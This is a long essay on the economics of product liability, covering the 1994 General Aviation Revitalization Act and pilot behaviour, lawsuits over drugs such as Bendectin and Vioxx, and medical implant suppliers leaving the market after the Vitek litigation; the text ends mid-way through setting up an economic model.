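Small planes last for decades, and before 1994 a manufacturer could face a suit over any plane it had ever built, an exposure known as the "long tail" of liability. One suit against Cessna concerned a 47-year-old plane. AIN's *Cessna Found Liable for $480M in Crash of 185* (2007) reports that a Florida jury awarded $480 million, including $400 million in punitive damages, to three people injured in the 1989 crash of a 1966 plane.

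A company remains liable for its old planes after it leaves the market. In the eight years after Cessna stopped making piston aircraft, it spent almost $25 million a year defending lawsuits, at least as much as it had once spent each year on research and development. Cessna couldn't reduce this bill by making its next model safer, because the lawsuits were over planes it had already sold. Liability for old planes can therefore bankrupt a manufacturer without giving it any new reason to be careful. The prospect of such liability might have encouraged more care when the company designed those planes, but companies give little weight to lawsuits 30 years away when they make business plans.

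The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 limited manufacturers' liability for old aircraft through a statute of repose, a law that ends the right to sue a fixed time after a product was sold. The limit is 18 years from the first delivery, and it applies to aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that are not on a scheduled passenger flight. A replacement part has its own 18-year limit. According to AVweb's *GARA*, a federal appeals court has ruled that the flight manual is also a part of the aircraft, so revising the manual can restart the 18-year period.

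The act has four exceptions. People can still sue over an older plane if the manufacturer misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs, or withheld required information from it. Patients on medical flights and people outside the aircraft can also sue, and a written warranty of more than 18 years remains enforceable.

Congress reasoned that 18 years of mandatory inspections should reveal any serious defect. Pilots had the most to lose from the act, but 92% of them supported it, because they believed lawsuits were raising prices and holding back new technology.

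Almost all the suits had alleged a defective design. After 18 years, the act blocks negligence claims as well as strict liability claims, so, like the vaccine act, it does not provide a comparison between the two kinds of liability.

### Fuel, recession and too many used planes

The timing doesn't fit the manufacturers' explanation well. Shipments fell sharply from 1980, but the price of liability insurance did not jump until several years later. Works in Progress quotes a Justice Department working group that found this insurance "readily available at declining cost" from the late 1970s to the early 1980s. In 1982 insurers paid out over 20 times as much for injuries in aircraft as they collected in premiums, so much of the cost had not yet reached the manufacturers.

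Other expensive leisure goods also sold badly. Consumer spending on private boats fell by 66% between 1979 and 1982, and shipments of recreational vehicles fell by 75% between 1978 and 1980. Fuel prices soared in 1979, banks' prime lending rate peaked at 19% in 1981, and a deep recession followed. Congress later repealed a tax credit that had made new planes cheaper for businesses.

The manufacturers had also built too many planes. Tarry and Truitt (1995), in *Rhetoric and Reality*, trace the boom of the late 1970s partly to dealers who bought planes hoping that inflation would raise their resale value. Flight schools also bought more because veterans were rushing to train before the government stopped subsidizing their lessons. When the boom ended, buyers could choose from thousands of cheap used planes that would fly for decades. Production had slumped before, falling from nearly 16,000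 planes in 1966 to under 8,000 in 1970.

In 1988 the president of the pilots' association, which later campaigned for the 1994 act, blamed the shortage of new planes on "unbelievable bad business decisions" by manufacturers and called product liability a symptom.

Lawsuits still seem to have contributed to the decline. Sales recovered after the slump of 1970 but not when the economy grew again in the mid-1980s. By then, manufacturers were paying much more for liability. Many buyers turned to kit planes, which owners assemble themselves and which expose the kit's maker to fewer lawsuits. From 1989 to 1992, new kit planes outnumbered new single-engine planes from the traditional manufacturers. People evidently still wanted to fly, but not at the price of a factory-built plane. Tarry and Truitt conclude that lawsuits made the decline deeper and perhaps longer but were not its main cause, which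 fits the evidence better than either side's account.

### Did liability really add $100,000 to each plane?

In 1987 the three main manufacturers put their annual liability costs at $70,000 to $100,000 for each plane they built. This measure is misleading because it divides the cost for a whole fleet by one year's production. In Tarry and Truitt's example, a manufacturer pays $20 million a year for insurance and builds 200 planes, which comes to $100,000 per new plane. But the insurance covers 100,000 planes, so the cost is only $200 a year for each plane covered.

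A better measure is how much future liability one more plane creates. GAO's figures allow a rough estimate. Claims and legal defence cost the industry $210 million in 1986, and the country had about 200,000 active planes in the mid-1980s, which gives $1,050 per plane per year. Over 28 years, GAO's figure for a plane's average life, that comes to about $29,400. The estimate assumes that a plane's claims cost the same every year, and it ignores interest, which would lower the total. It also averages across all types of plane, from two-seat trainers to business jets. Even so, it suggests that liability was a serious cost when the average plane sold for about $112,000 in 1990, though less than half the lowest figure the manufacturers gave.

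By the same arithmetic, the act could not make new planes much cheaper. It removed liability for the last 10 of those 28 years, or about $10,500 per plane, and manufacturers discount those years most heavily when they set prices. The act did far more to relieve companies of claims over planes they had already sold.

### The recovery after 1994

Cessna reopened its single-engine production lines in 1996, and Piper came out of bankruptcy. Shipments tripled from 928 in 1994 to 2,816 in 2000. One large manufacturer told GAO that it was defending about 80 lawsuits, down from about 900 in the early 1980s. The trade association said that manufacturers had increased research and development spending by more than 150%.

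A group of aviation experts asked by GAO rated the act as the most important reason for the growth in manufacturing, followed by the strong economy and fractional ownership, in which several companies or people each buy a share of a plane, usually a business jet. State and local governments also gave Cessna free land, tax relief and $20 million in cash for its new factory. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the increase the act caused.

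The average price of a new piston plane rose from $162,000 in 1994 to $220,000 in 1999, an increase of 25% after inflation. Manufacturers said part of the increase came from better equipment. Comparing the same model over time avoids some of that problem, and Cessna's general counsel said a Cessna 172 cost $3,000 less in 1997 than in 1986, after inflation. A modest saving like this is about what we would expect from the arithmetic.

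Three decades later, the industry still ships far fewer planes than it did at its peak. GAMA (2026), the manufacturers' association, counts 3,230 planes shipped in 2025, of which 1,782 had piston engines, 594 were turboprops and 854 were business jets. In 1978 manufacturers sold about 14,000 piston planes. The 2025 count includes foreign manufacturers, which have taken some of the market, so American production has fallen even more than these figures suggest.

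If lawsuits over old planes had been the main reason sales were low, ending most of those lawsuits should have raised sales more. The manufacturers could reply that they still face 18 years of liability on every plane they sell. The act also shifted some of the burden to maintenance shops and flight schools, which injured people sued instead. Rodriguez reports that insurance rates tripled for some of these businesses.

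### Pilots who could no longer sue

The best evidence from the act concerns pilots' behavior. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, asked whether pilots take more care when they cannot expect compensation from a manufacturer.

Suppose an extra inspection costs a plane's owner $300 and reduces the expected loss from accidents by $500, so it is worth doing. If the owner expects to recover half of any loss from the manufacturer, the inspection saves the owner only $250, so the owner skips it. When the plane turns 18 and the right to sue ends, the owner bears the whole loss and pays for the inspection.

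This effect, user moral hazard, is usually hard to measure because a change in liability affects both manufacturers and users. If manufacturers become liable, they may build safer products while users grow careless, and the accident rate shows only the combined result. The 1994 act avoided this problem because a plane that turned 18 in 1995 had left the factory in 1977, and its manufacturer could no longer change the design. *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok's post on the blog Marginal Revolution, explains that this let the two economists isolate the response of pilots and owners. For the same reason, their study cannot show whether liability makes manufacturers more careful.

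In their working paper, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) linked the federal register of aircraft to accident records from 1982 to 2003. From more than 210,000 planes, they drew 10,000 that had been in an accident and 10,000 that had not, then weighted the two groups to match the whole fleet. Their main test was a difference-in-differences comparison of planes over 18 years old with younger ones. They controlled for each plane's age, model, year of manufacture, type of owner and approved uses.

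| Comparison in the working paper | Change in the yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Planes over 18 against younger planes, before and after 1994 | 11.2% lower |
| Planes that turned 18 after the act had passed | 11.6% lower |
| Planes aged 19 against planes aged 17 | About 15% lower, but not statistically significant |
| A false test that treats 1987 as the year of the act | Slightly higher, not statistically significant |

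The published version estimates the fall in accidents at about 13.6%. In the working paper, the normal rate was about 7.4 accidents per 1,000 planes a year, and the act prevented a little under one of those. The estimate depends on how the model treats age. If risk is assumed to change in a straight line as a plane gets older, the fall is 19%. The placebo test suggests that planes did not become safer relative to younger ones at 18 years old for some other reason.

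Helland and Tabarrok also found that once a model lost its liability cover, the share of its planes in active use fell by about 5% and night flying fell by 67%. Night flights had made up only 13% of hours, but they are more dangerous, with 28% of night accidents killing someone compared with 15% of daytime ones. Total hours flown seemed to fall too, though the evidence was weak. The survey behind these figures covered only two years after the act. Part of the fall in accidents probably came from less flying, the activity-level effect that Shavell predicted for victims who lose their compensation.

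It was harder to tell whether pilots took more precautions, because the records describe precautions only for planes that crashed, and careful pilots crash less. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, because careful and careless pilots are more nearly equally likely to have these. In that group, pilots of planes past the cutoff were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected within the past year. The share of all recorded precautions that they took rose by about a tenth.

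The whole fall in accidents came from minor ones, which should limit confidence in the study. Minor accidents were only 12% of the total, so they would have had to disappear almost completely to produce the overall fall, and Helland and Tabarrok admit that such a drop is too large to believe. A right to sue would plausibly matter less when a pilot's own life is at stake, which could explain why serious accidents did not decline. But owners who can't sue may also have less reason to report a minor accident, which could produce the same pattern. The finding also undermines the paper's calculation that the act might save 58 lives a year, which depends on fatal accidents having fallen as much as minor ones.

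Pilots are also unusual users because they have training, detailed safety information and direct control over most of the risk. Pilot error causes more than two-thirds of accidents. Helland and Tabarrok warn that reducing liability for other products might not make users more careful.

### Did liability make aircraft safer?

The effect on manufacturers is much less clear. In a study published by the Brookings Institution, Robert Martin compared fatal accident rates from 1950 to 1969 with those from 1970 to 1989, after strict liability had spread. The rate fell more slowly in the later period, and Martin concluded that strict liability had discouraged safety improvements.

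This comparison is weak, as Tarry and Truitt point out, because the industry was young in the 1950s and made the easiest improvements first. Progress would probably have slowed under any liability rule. Andrew Craig, writing in the same Brookings volume, found that the fatality rate did not change between 1962 and 1986. He thought the effects of regulation and liability could not be separated. Neither study had a comparison group unaffected by the change in the law, so neither can isolate the effect of liability.

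Rodriguez argues that the act did no harm, because accidents fell from 10.67 per 100,000 flight hours in 1983 to 6.56 in 2002, and fell faster after the act than before it. But most planes flying in 2002 had been designed before 1994, when their manufacturers expected to be liable for them indefinitely. If the act made manufacturers less careful, the effect on the accident rate would appear only slowly, as newer designs replaced older ones.

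Liability can also affect safety by raising the price of new planes. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) argues that liability discouraged people from replacing old planes, and estimates that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also pushed some buyers towards homebuilt planes, which crash more often. A study of new planes alone would miss these dangers of heavy liability. But the paper attributes the whole 90% fall in sales to liability. If recession, fuel prices and the glut of used planes caused much of that fall, they also caused much of the increase in accidents.

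### The Beech V-tail

In one case, liability improved a design that the regulator had left alone. In 1947 Beech introduced the Bonanza, a popular plane with a V-shaped tail, and eventually sold more than 10,000. In the early 1950s it enlarged the tail surfaces but did not move the beam inside them, which left the front of the tail poorly supported. About 250 of the planes broke up in the air, killing more than 500 people. Government investigators found that an otherwise identical Bonanza with an ordinary tail broke up less than a twentieth as often.

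In 1956 and 1958, federal accident investigators recommended strengthening or retesting the tail, but Beech refused and the regulator did not force it to act. Beech calculated in an internal 1958 study that an ordinary tail would add $1,047 to the cost of each plane, excluding new tools and development. For 10,000 planes, that comes to about $10.5 million, or roughly $22,000 for each life saved if the ordinary tail had prevented 95% of the deaths. The precaution was clearly worth taking under Hand's test, so a court that knew these facts could have held Beech liable for negligence, without relying on strict liability.

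For decades Beech blamed pilots for flying too fast, and it won every suit until one over the death of Joseph Beyer, a professional pilot whose Bonanza broke up over Alabama in 1979. Witnesses on the ground had seen the plane flying nearly level when it broke up, which made Beech's usual defence harder to believe. The first jury could not agree, but in 1985 a second jury blamed the design of the tail. Beech then developed a repair and described it in a May 1987 service bulletin, and an FAA directive required owners to carry it out.

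Beech faced other pressures besides the verdict. A well-known member of the Bonanza owners' society had died in one of the planes, and Beech had failed to stop the FAA from releasing a critical report. Tarry and Truitt's account also relies heavily on an article in a magazine for trial lawyers. Still, the case is a strong counterexample to Philipson and colleagues' argument that liability adds little where a regulator already sets the standard. Aviation was one of the country's most closely regulated industries, yet the known defect went unrepaired for about 30 years.

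Beyer's plane was 23 years old when it crashed, so the 1994 act would have let his family sue only under one of its exceptions. Rodriguez thinks they would probably have succeeded, because Beech seems to have concealed what it knew. But the act requires families to state specific facts about the concealment in their complaint, and the documents that prove it may not emerge until after they sue.

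## Prescription drugs

American drug companies need FDA approval to sell a drug, and patients can still sue them over it. Some waves of lawsuits have followed serious harm, while others have driven useful products off the market. Economists have measured how liability affects the number of prescriptions doctors write, but nobody has a good estimate of how it affects the development of new drugs.

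### Why companies face lawsuits over approved drugs

*Regulation, Litigation, and Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Jaffe, 1994) put the average cost of bringing a new drug to market at $359 million and the time at about 12 years. Even so, the last round of trials before approval usually includes only 1,000 to 3,000 patients. Suppose a side effect occurs in one user in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people has about a one-in-four chance of producing even one case, but if a million people take the drug after approval, about 100 will have the side effect.

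Most suits therefore allege that the company failed to warn about a risk. The company usually has to warn the doctor rather than the patient, because the law treats the doctor as a "learned intermediary" who decides whether the drug is suitable. Courts have disagreed about whether makers of prescription contraceptives must also warn women directly.

Plaintiffs often bring these claims under strict product liability, but the test is very close to negligence, as it is for design defects. The Institute of Medicine's *Contraceptive Research and Development* (1996) explains that an earlier edition of the Restatement exempts "unavoidably unsafe" products, such as drugs and vaccines, if the company prepares them properly and gives proper warnings. The company must warn about risks that it knew of or should have discovered with reasonable skill and foresight, but it is not liable for risks that nobody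 could have known about.

Some state courts have rejected the exemption. Liability for badly made batches is also stricter, but *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014) describes suits over them as a minor expense because the FDA regulates drug factories.

Most courts have treated FDA approval as evidence in the company's favor but not as a complete defense. Helland and colleagues collected 665 drug trials from 1990 to 2009 and found that plaintiffs won damages in about 41% of them, with an average award of $15.85 million. Juries awarded punitive damages in 4% of the trials, and those awards averaged $43 million. Companies settle most suits before trial, so these figures don't describe the typical claim.

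Claims also cluster around a few products. Jaffe reports that in a RAND study published in 1988, two products, Bendectin and the Dalkon Shield, accounted for 60% of the federal suits against the industry. Liability is a modest expense for most drugs, but there is a small chance of thousands of suits at once.

### Bendectin

Bendectin was the only prescription drug the FDA had approved for nausea in pregnancy. Women took it in more than 30 million pregnancies after its introduction in 1956. From 1969, some scientific articles suggested that it might cause birth defects, and parents began to sue the manufacturer, Merrell Dow. No sound study established a link, and the FDA continued to regard the drug as safe.

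Jaffe counts nearly 1,700 suits over Bendectin. *There's a Cure for Frivolous Drug Lawsuits*, a 2004 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, gives nearly 2,000 and says that no judgment against the manufacturer, Merrell Dow, survived. The company nevertheless withdrew the drug in 1983, when legal fees and insurance cost $18 million a year and annual sales were $20 million.

A harmless drug could attract so many suits because birth defects are common. About 3% of babies have one whether or not their mothers took any drug, so 30 million pregnancies would produce about 900,000. If one in 530 of those families sued, that would account for all 1,700 suits. A company's exposure to mistaken claims depends on how many people use its product and how common the illness is, so a popular, harmless drug can have more potential plaintiffs than a dangerous drug with few users.

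Jaffe adds that the rate of birth defects did not fall after the withdrawal, while hospital treatment for severe nausea in pregnancy came to cost nearly $40 million a year. That figure, from the drug industry's trade association, is the total cost of treatment rather than the increase after the withdrawal, so it overstates what the withdrawal cost. The FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under a new name in 2013, although Jaffe had thought a replacement unlikely. American women had gone without an approved drug for 30 years.

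Replacing strict liability with negligence would not have solved Merrell Dow's problem, since under either rule parents must prove that the drug caused the birth defect. The company's costs came from litigating causation repeatedly, often against experts whose claims had little scientific support. In a later Bendectin case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court required federal judges to check that expert evidence is scientifically reliable before a jury hears it. That requirement addresses the cause of Bendectin's withdrawal more directly than a switch to negligence would.

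### Contraceptive research after the Dalkon Shield

The Dalkon Shield was an intrauterine device (IUD), a contraceptive that a doctor places in the womb. Its maker, A.H. Robins, stopped selling it in 1974 after reports of serious pelvic infections. According to Wikipedia's *Dalkon Shield*, the company faced more than 300,000 suits and filed for bankruptcy in 1985. IUDs of this kind did not need FDA approval until 1976, so the suits concerned a product that no regulator had checked in advance.

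The suits then spread to better products. Segal (1997) reports that Searle and Ortho withdrew their copper IUDs because of the cost of defending them in court, although no scientific evidence showed that the design was faulty. Segal had led research at the Population Council, the nonprofit that developed one of these devices, but the Institute of Medicine gives a similar account. Liability insurance for IUDs became almost impossible to buy in the United States, and for a time only one model remained on sale there. Meanwhile, European women were returning to IUDs as new research indicated that earlier studies had exaggerated the risks.

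Companies also cut back on research into new contraceptives. Nine large American firms had entered the field during the 1950s and 1960s, but by the end of the 1980s only Ortho and Wyeth-Ayerst were still doing significant research. The Manhattan Institute cites a report that American companies spent $22 million on contraceptive research in 1995, less than 1% of the $2.9 billion that Americans spent on contraceptives that year.

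Contraceptives expose their manufacturers to unusual legal risks. Healthy women take them for years, so a harmful effect may appear long after a company has sold millions of doses. A child who blames an injury on a parent's contraceptive may be able to sue 20 years after birth. At the start of the 1980s, the pill made up just under 4% of the prescription drug market but drew more new lawsuits each year than any other drug.

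But lawsuits were only one of the industry's problems. The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine's *Developing New Contraceptives* (1990) describes FDA safety testing as "a principal and highly controversial obstacle" to new hormonal contraceptives. A company had to start a seven-year study in dogs and a ten-year study in monkeys before it could begin large human trials of such a drug. The dogs were beagles, which many scientists considered a poor choice because the breed is prone to breast tumors. In 1987, when most of the companies had already left, the FDA dropped the monkey study and cut the dog study to three years.

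The cost of bringing a new drug of any kind to market also rose, from $54 million in 1976 to $125 million in 1986, by one estimate in the 1990 report. Longer testing left companies less time to sell each drug under patent. By 1982 sterilization had become the most common method of contraception in the United States, and political conflict over abortion made the contraceptive field unattractive to large companies.

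The companies' decisions suggest that fear of suits was not the whole explanation. Syntex, Searle, Upjohn and Parke-Davis gave up contraceptive research but went on selling the contraceptives they already had. Selling contraceptives exposes a company to suits, so a company that wanted only to escape liability would have stopped selling them too. But a company with decades of experience selling an old pill can predict the old pill's legal costs much better than a new one's, and this uncertainty may have deterred research even where the existing business was profitable.

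Innovation moved largely to European firms such as Organon and Schering. This fits the liability explanation, but American companies also faced different regulators and politics, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of lawsuits. *Contraceptive Development*, a summary in the journal Family Planning Perspectives, reports that the 1990 committee took liability seriously enough to recommend a federal product liability law. *Liability concerns in contraceptive research and development* (Segal, 1999) also lists lawsuits as one of several deterrents. There is good evidence that lawsuits drove copper IUDs off the market, but nobody has worked out how much of the fall in research was due to lawsuits.

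### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx did harm patients. Merck began selling it in 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004, after one of the company's own trials found that long-term users had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as patients taking a placebo. A trial published in 2000 had already found more heart attacks among Vioxx users than among users of naproxen, an older painkiller, but Merck had attributed the difference to a protective effect of naproxen.

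In 2005 a Texas jury awarded the widow of a Vioxx user more than $250 million, most of it in punitive damages. A state cap on punitive damages limited what she could collect to $26 million, and an appeals court later overturned the whole award. In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion, roughly two years of Vioxx sales at their 2003 level, to settle claims by users who had suffered a heart attack or stroke.

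The Vioxx suits gave injured people some compensation, but a clinical trial revealed the danger that led Merck to stop selling the drug. The best argument for liability here is deterrence. The FDA depends on companies for much of its safety information, and a company that expects to pay billions for ignoring an early warning has a reason to investigate it. However, Merck could have expected such suits in 2000, and it kept selling the drug for four more years. Vioxx therefore doesn't show that the threat of liability works, though the size of the settlement may have made other companies more cautious.

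### Garber's two reviews

In *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices* (1993), Steven Garber, an economist at the research organization RAND, tried to look beyond individual cases by combining simulations and existing data with interviews at three large drug companies. He found that liability had encouraged safer designs for medical devices but had also caused companies to withdraw products that most doctors considered beneficial. Its effects on prices and innovation were mixed.

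Twenty years later, Garber (2013), in *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation*, reviewed the earlier research and added histories of later mass litigation, including suits over Vioxx, the fen-phen diet pills and the cholesterol drug Baycol. He found that almost all plausible examples of liability reducing a drug's supply or raising its price dated from before 1990. Yet suits with thousands of claimants continued through the 1990s and 2000s.

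Bendectin and the copper IUDs belong to the earlier period, so they are a poor guide to the effects of heavy litigation today. Stricter rules on scientific evidence may be one reason for the change. Another may be that later suits more often concerned drugs with proven dangers, which companies would have withdrawn anyway.

Garber concluded that nobody can determine whether the benefits of drug liability exceed its costs. He was more confident that making companies pay for withholding safety information from the FDA and doctors tends to discourage them from withholding it. He also concluded that vague standards for punitive damages do harm, and that fear of lawsuits leads companies to add long warnings of little use to doctors. In both reviews, he favored clearer standards for punitive damages and more emphasis on compliance with FDA rules.

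### How more liability can increase sales

Helland and colleagues found that doctors wrote more prescriptions in states where the law exposed drug companies to larger damages. Economists usually expect liability to have the opposite effect, reducing sales of a risky product by making it more expensive.

Their explanation is that an injured patient can sue both the company and the doctor, and the suit against the company often depends on the doctor's testimony that its warning was inadequate. When the company faces large damages, the patient's lawyer has a strong reason to accept little money from the doctor in return for that testimony. Raising the company's liability therefore reduces the doctor's.

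The other part of the explanation is that a drug company sells each drug at about the same price across the country, partly because the firms that manage drug benefits for insurers negotiate nationally. That price includes the company's average liability across all states, so a change in liability in one small state barely affects it.

In an invented example, a prescription costs the company 10 to produce and causes an expected harm of 4. The company and the doctor are each liable for half the harm. The company charges 12 and the doctor expects to pay 2 in liability, which adds up to the full cost to society of 14. A state with 2% of national sales then raises the company's share of liability from half to three-quarters.

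| Situation | National price | Doctor's expected liability | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states divide liability equally | 12.00 | 2.00 | 14.00 |
| One small state shifts liability to the company | 12.02 | 1.00 | 13.02 |
| Every state shifts liability to the company | 13.00 | 1.00 | 14.00 |

In the small state, the total cost of a prescription falls by almost 1 although the drug is no safer, so doctors there prescribe more of it. Patients in the other 49 states pay most of the extra liability through the national price. If every state makes the change, the price rises enough to cancel the effect. The company uses the same warnings everywhere, so a change in one small state gives it little reason to improve them.

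Helland and colleagues tested this with insurance records covering 1,227 drugs from 1997 to 2007. They measured companies' liability by state limits on punitive damages, and doctors' liability by state limits on pain-and-suffering damages in malpractice cases. During those years six states introduced limits on punitive damages in product cases and two removed them, so the researchers could make a difference-in-differences comparison.

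They first checked whether liability moved between companies and doctors. Limits on punitive damages raised the average malpractice payment by 13% to 14% in cases involving medication errors but had no effect in other malpractice cases, as the theory predicts.

Prescriptions followed the same pattern. Higher liability for drug companies increased prescriptions by more than 20% where doctors had no protection from large malpractice awards, but had no statistically significant effect where state law already protected them. The increase was about 25% for drugs without a black box warning, the FDA's most serious, and a statistically insignificant 12% for drugs with one. This difference may arise because a company that has already disclosed a danger has less liability left to share. The published version, *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2020),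 also reports more prescriptions where doctors lack protection, but fewer where they have it.

The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Juries rarely award punitive damages, and suits against drug companies cost only about 2% of drug sales. A change in such a small cost seems unlikely to lead doctors to write a fifth more prescriptions, unless they fear lawsuits far more than the money at stake justifies. The raw difference between states without protection for doctors was much smaller, at 7.4%. Doctors also do not pay for most of the drugs they prescribe, so the price affects them less directly than in the model.

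The study counts prescriptions, not injuries, so it doesn't show whether patients were worse off. Some of the extra prescriptions may have helped people whose doctors had been too cautious. The study also doesn't show how liability affects the development of new drugs, and the uniform price helps explain why state laws are poor evidence on that question. Companies decide whether to develop a drug based on national or worldwide sales, so a change in one state's law will barely affect their research budgets, even if the same change nationwide would have a large effect.

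### Michigan and two Supreme Court decisions

Michigan gave drug companies the most generous protection of any state. Under a 1995 law, a company was not liable for a drug that the FDA had approved if the drug and its label complied with federal requirements. The law made exceptions for companies that bribed the FDA or withheld information from it. The legislature repealed the protection in 2023.

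Michigan has only about 3% of the country's population, so comparing drug development before and after its 1995 liability shield would reveal almost nothing about the effect of a national one. A study of prescriptions and injuries would be more useful. Helland and colleagues' reasoning implies that protecting drug companies should have left doctors with more of the liability and made them more cautious. But Michigan also limits malpractice damages, so the effect might be small.

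In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court considered whether FDA approval of a drug's label protects the manufacturer from state lawsuits nationwide. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, had lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected Wyeth's nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it enter an artery. She argued that the label should have warned more strongly against that method. Wyeth replied that the FDA had approved the label. The Court ruled for Levine by six votes to three, because federal rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Court had blocked many similar suits over medical devices.

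*Levine* is a weak natural experiment, even though it applied to the whole country on a known date. Most courts had already refused to treat FDA approval as a complete defense, so the decision mainly confirmed the existing rule. It ended the companies' hope of an exemption but did not increase the damages they were already paying. Even if research had fallen after 2009, the financial crisis and the expiry of major patents could also have explained the decline.

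Two years later, *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) changed the law much more sharply for generic drugs, the cheaper copies that other companies sell once a patent expires. Gladys Mensing developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic stomach drug for several years. The Court held, five to four, that she could not sue the manufacturer for failing to warn her, because federal law requires a generic to carry the same label as the brand-name drug and the manufacturer could not have added a warning on its own. A patient's right to sue could now depend on whether the pharmacist had supplied the brand-name drug or the generic.

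Brand-name and generic drugs offer a better comparison, because patients took the same drug under two different liability rules. Researchers could use this comparison to measure how lawsuits affect prices or the speed at which companies report new dangers. It is much less useful for studying innovation, because generic companies mostly copy existing drugs.

The decision could still affect innovation if patients who cannot sue the generic company instead sue the company that invented the drug and wrote the label. In 2018 Massachusetts's highest court allowed such suits in *Rafferty v. Merck*, but only where the inventor had acted recklessly. *When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) quotes a business group's warning to that court that excessive liability would "substantially disrupt" companies' ability to invest in further innovation. The warning is plausible,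 because a company would be paying for injuries from a product that earns it nothing. But it comes from an interested party and includes no estimate of how much research would be lost.

Galasso and Luo knew of only two earlier empirical studies linking liability to innovation, one of large manufacturers in general and the other of medical devices. Neither isolates prescription drugs. The closest figure comes from Higgins (2018), who studied how investors reacted when regulators made companies change a drug's label. The companies lost an average of $569 million to $882 million in value, of which $186 million was lost sales of the drug itself. Higgins attributes the remaining $383 million to $696 million to a decline in future innovation, but it could also include the cost of lawsuits that investors expect after a new safety warning. The estimate therefore does not separate the cost of liability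 from the loss of research.

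## Medical implants and the suppliers who withdrew

In the early 1990s, several large chemical companies stopped selling materials to American makers of medical implants because patients had sued them over implants that other companies designed and sold. Inventors then patented fewer new implants than expected from the growth in patents on other medical devices. The episode is some of the strongest evidence that liability can slow innovation, although most of the companies that cut back on inventing were not the ones being sued.

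### Vitek's jaw implants

Charles Homsy, a prosthetics researcher in Houston, founded Vitek in 1969 to make implants from Proplast, a spongy material he had invented. Vitek's jaw joint implant had Proplast on one side, for the patient's tissue to grow into, and a smooth Teflon film on the other to protect it from wear. The chemical company DuPont made the film and the Teflon resin used in Proplast. Each implant sold for at least $50 and contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material.

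The federal appeals judge Bowman (1996) wrote in *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* that DuPont had warned about this use from the start. In 1967 the company told Homsy's hospital that it did not make Teflon for medical purposes and cited published reports that pure Teflon implants tended to disintegrate in load-bearing joints. Homsy replied that later research had solved the problem. The hospital signed a disclaimer accepting responsibility, and DuPont filled its orders. Two FDA advisory committees later judged Proplast safe, and the FDA allowed Vitek to sell the jaw implant in 1983.

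By the late 1980s the film was breaking into particles that irritated tissue, and surgeons were finding damaged bone. DuPont stopped supplying Vitek in November 1989, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Vitek had made as many as 30,000 of the implants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Orders Recall of Jaw Implants* (1991). The Los Angeles Times (1994) described a patient who took methadone for the pain and was no better after four operations.

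### 651 lawsuits over five cents of Teflon

Vitek could no longer pay damages, so patients sued DuPont. Galasso and Luo count 651 suits, involving 1,605 patients and spouses in more than 40 states. The plaintiffs in the federal cases claimed both strict liability and negligence. They argued that the film's design was defective for use in a jaw implant and that DuPont should have warned doctors and patients directly.

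DuPont had a good defense to both claims. American courts rarely hold the supplier of a safe, general-purpose material responsible for a product that someone else designed. A supplier can be liable if its material is defective or if it helped design the product. In 1996 Bowman and two other judges upheld the dismissal of about 280 suits on this ground. They reasoned that Vitek had chosen an unsuitable material, and that a supplier could not keep an expert in every customer's line of business to check such choices.

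The litigation still took ten years and cost DuPont more than $40 million, or about $61,000 per suit. Galasso and Luo report that the company eventually won every suit that went to trial. It lost at least one at first. According to The Gray Sheet's *DuPont*, a trade-press report, an Oregon decision awarded a patient, Judy Hoyt, $468,000 for failure to warn, and DuPont planned to appeal. In *Hoyt v. Vitek, Inc.* (1995), the Oregon Court of Appeals ruled for DuPont against another patient, Lisa Morss.

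DuPont's total revenue from the jaw implants was a few thousand dollars. To recover the $40 million cost of fighting the claims, it would have had to charge over $1,300 more for the material in each of the 30,000 implants. As with Bendectin, most of the claims failed, so replacing strict liability with negligence would have saved DuPont little. A quick and reliable way to dismiss the suits would have saved it much more.

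### The suppliers leave

Silicone suppliers had a similar experience with breast implants. Patients sued Dow Chemical, Corning, General Electric and Union Carbide. Dow Corning, a leading implant manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. The industry usually counts an implant as permanent if it stays in the body for more than 30 days. In January 1993 DuPont told customers that it would phase out sales for permanent implants within about a year, citing the "unpredictable and excessive costs of doing business" with their makers. It would supply materials for temporary implants only under a special contract, and it did not change its policy for other medical devices.

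The device makers' trade association commissioned a survey in which about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded that the customer promise to cover their legal costs and prove it had the insurance and assets to do so. The problem also spread beyond plastics. Paul Citron, a vice president of the device maker Medtronic, said in 1994 that some established manufacturers had refused to supply chips for implants.

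Device makers could not easily switch to another material. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) notes that an artificial heart valve may have to open and close more than 600 million times without failing or damaging blood cells. Companies told Congress that finding and testing substitutes was extremely expensive and took money away from new products. Some companies stockpiled the materials they could still buy.

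### Why a supplier abandons a small market

Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a model of a supplier that sells one material to implant makers and to a much larger group of other industries. Implant makers differ in how much the material is worth to them after they have paid to develop a device, and these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a price *p*, a share 1 − *p* of them buy the material and develop their devices. The material costs nothing to produce, but each unit sold for an implant brings the supplier an expected liability cost of *l*, which includes legal fees and the burden of uncertainty. The supplier's profit from implants is therefore:

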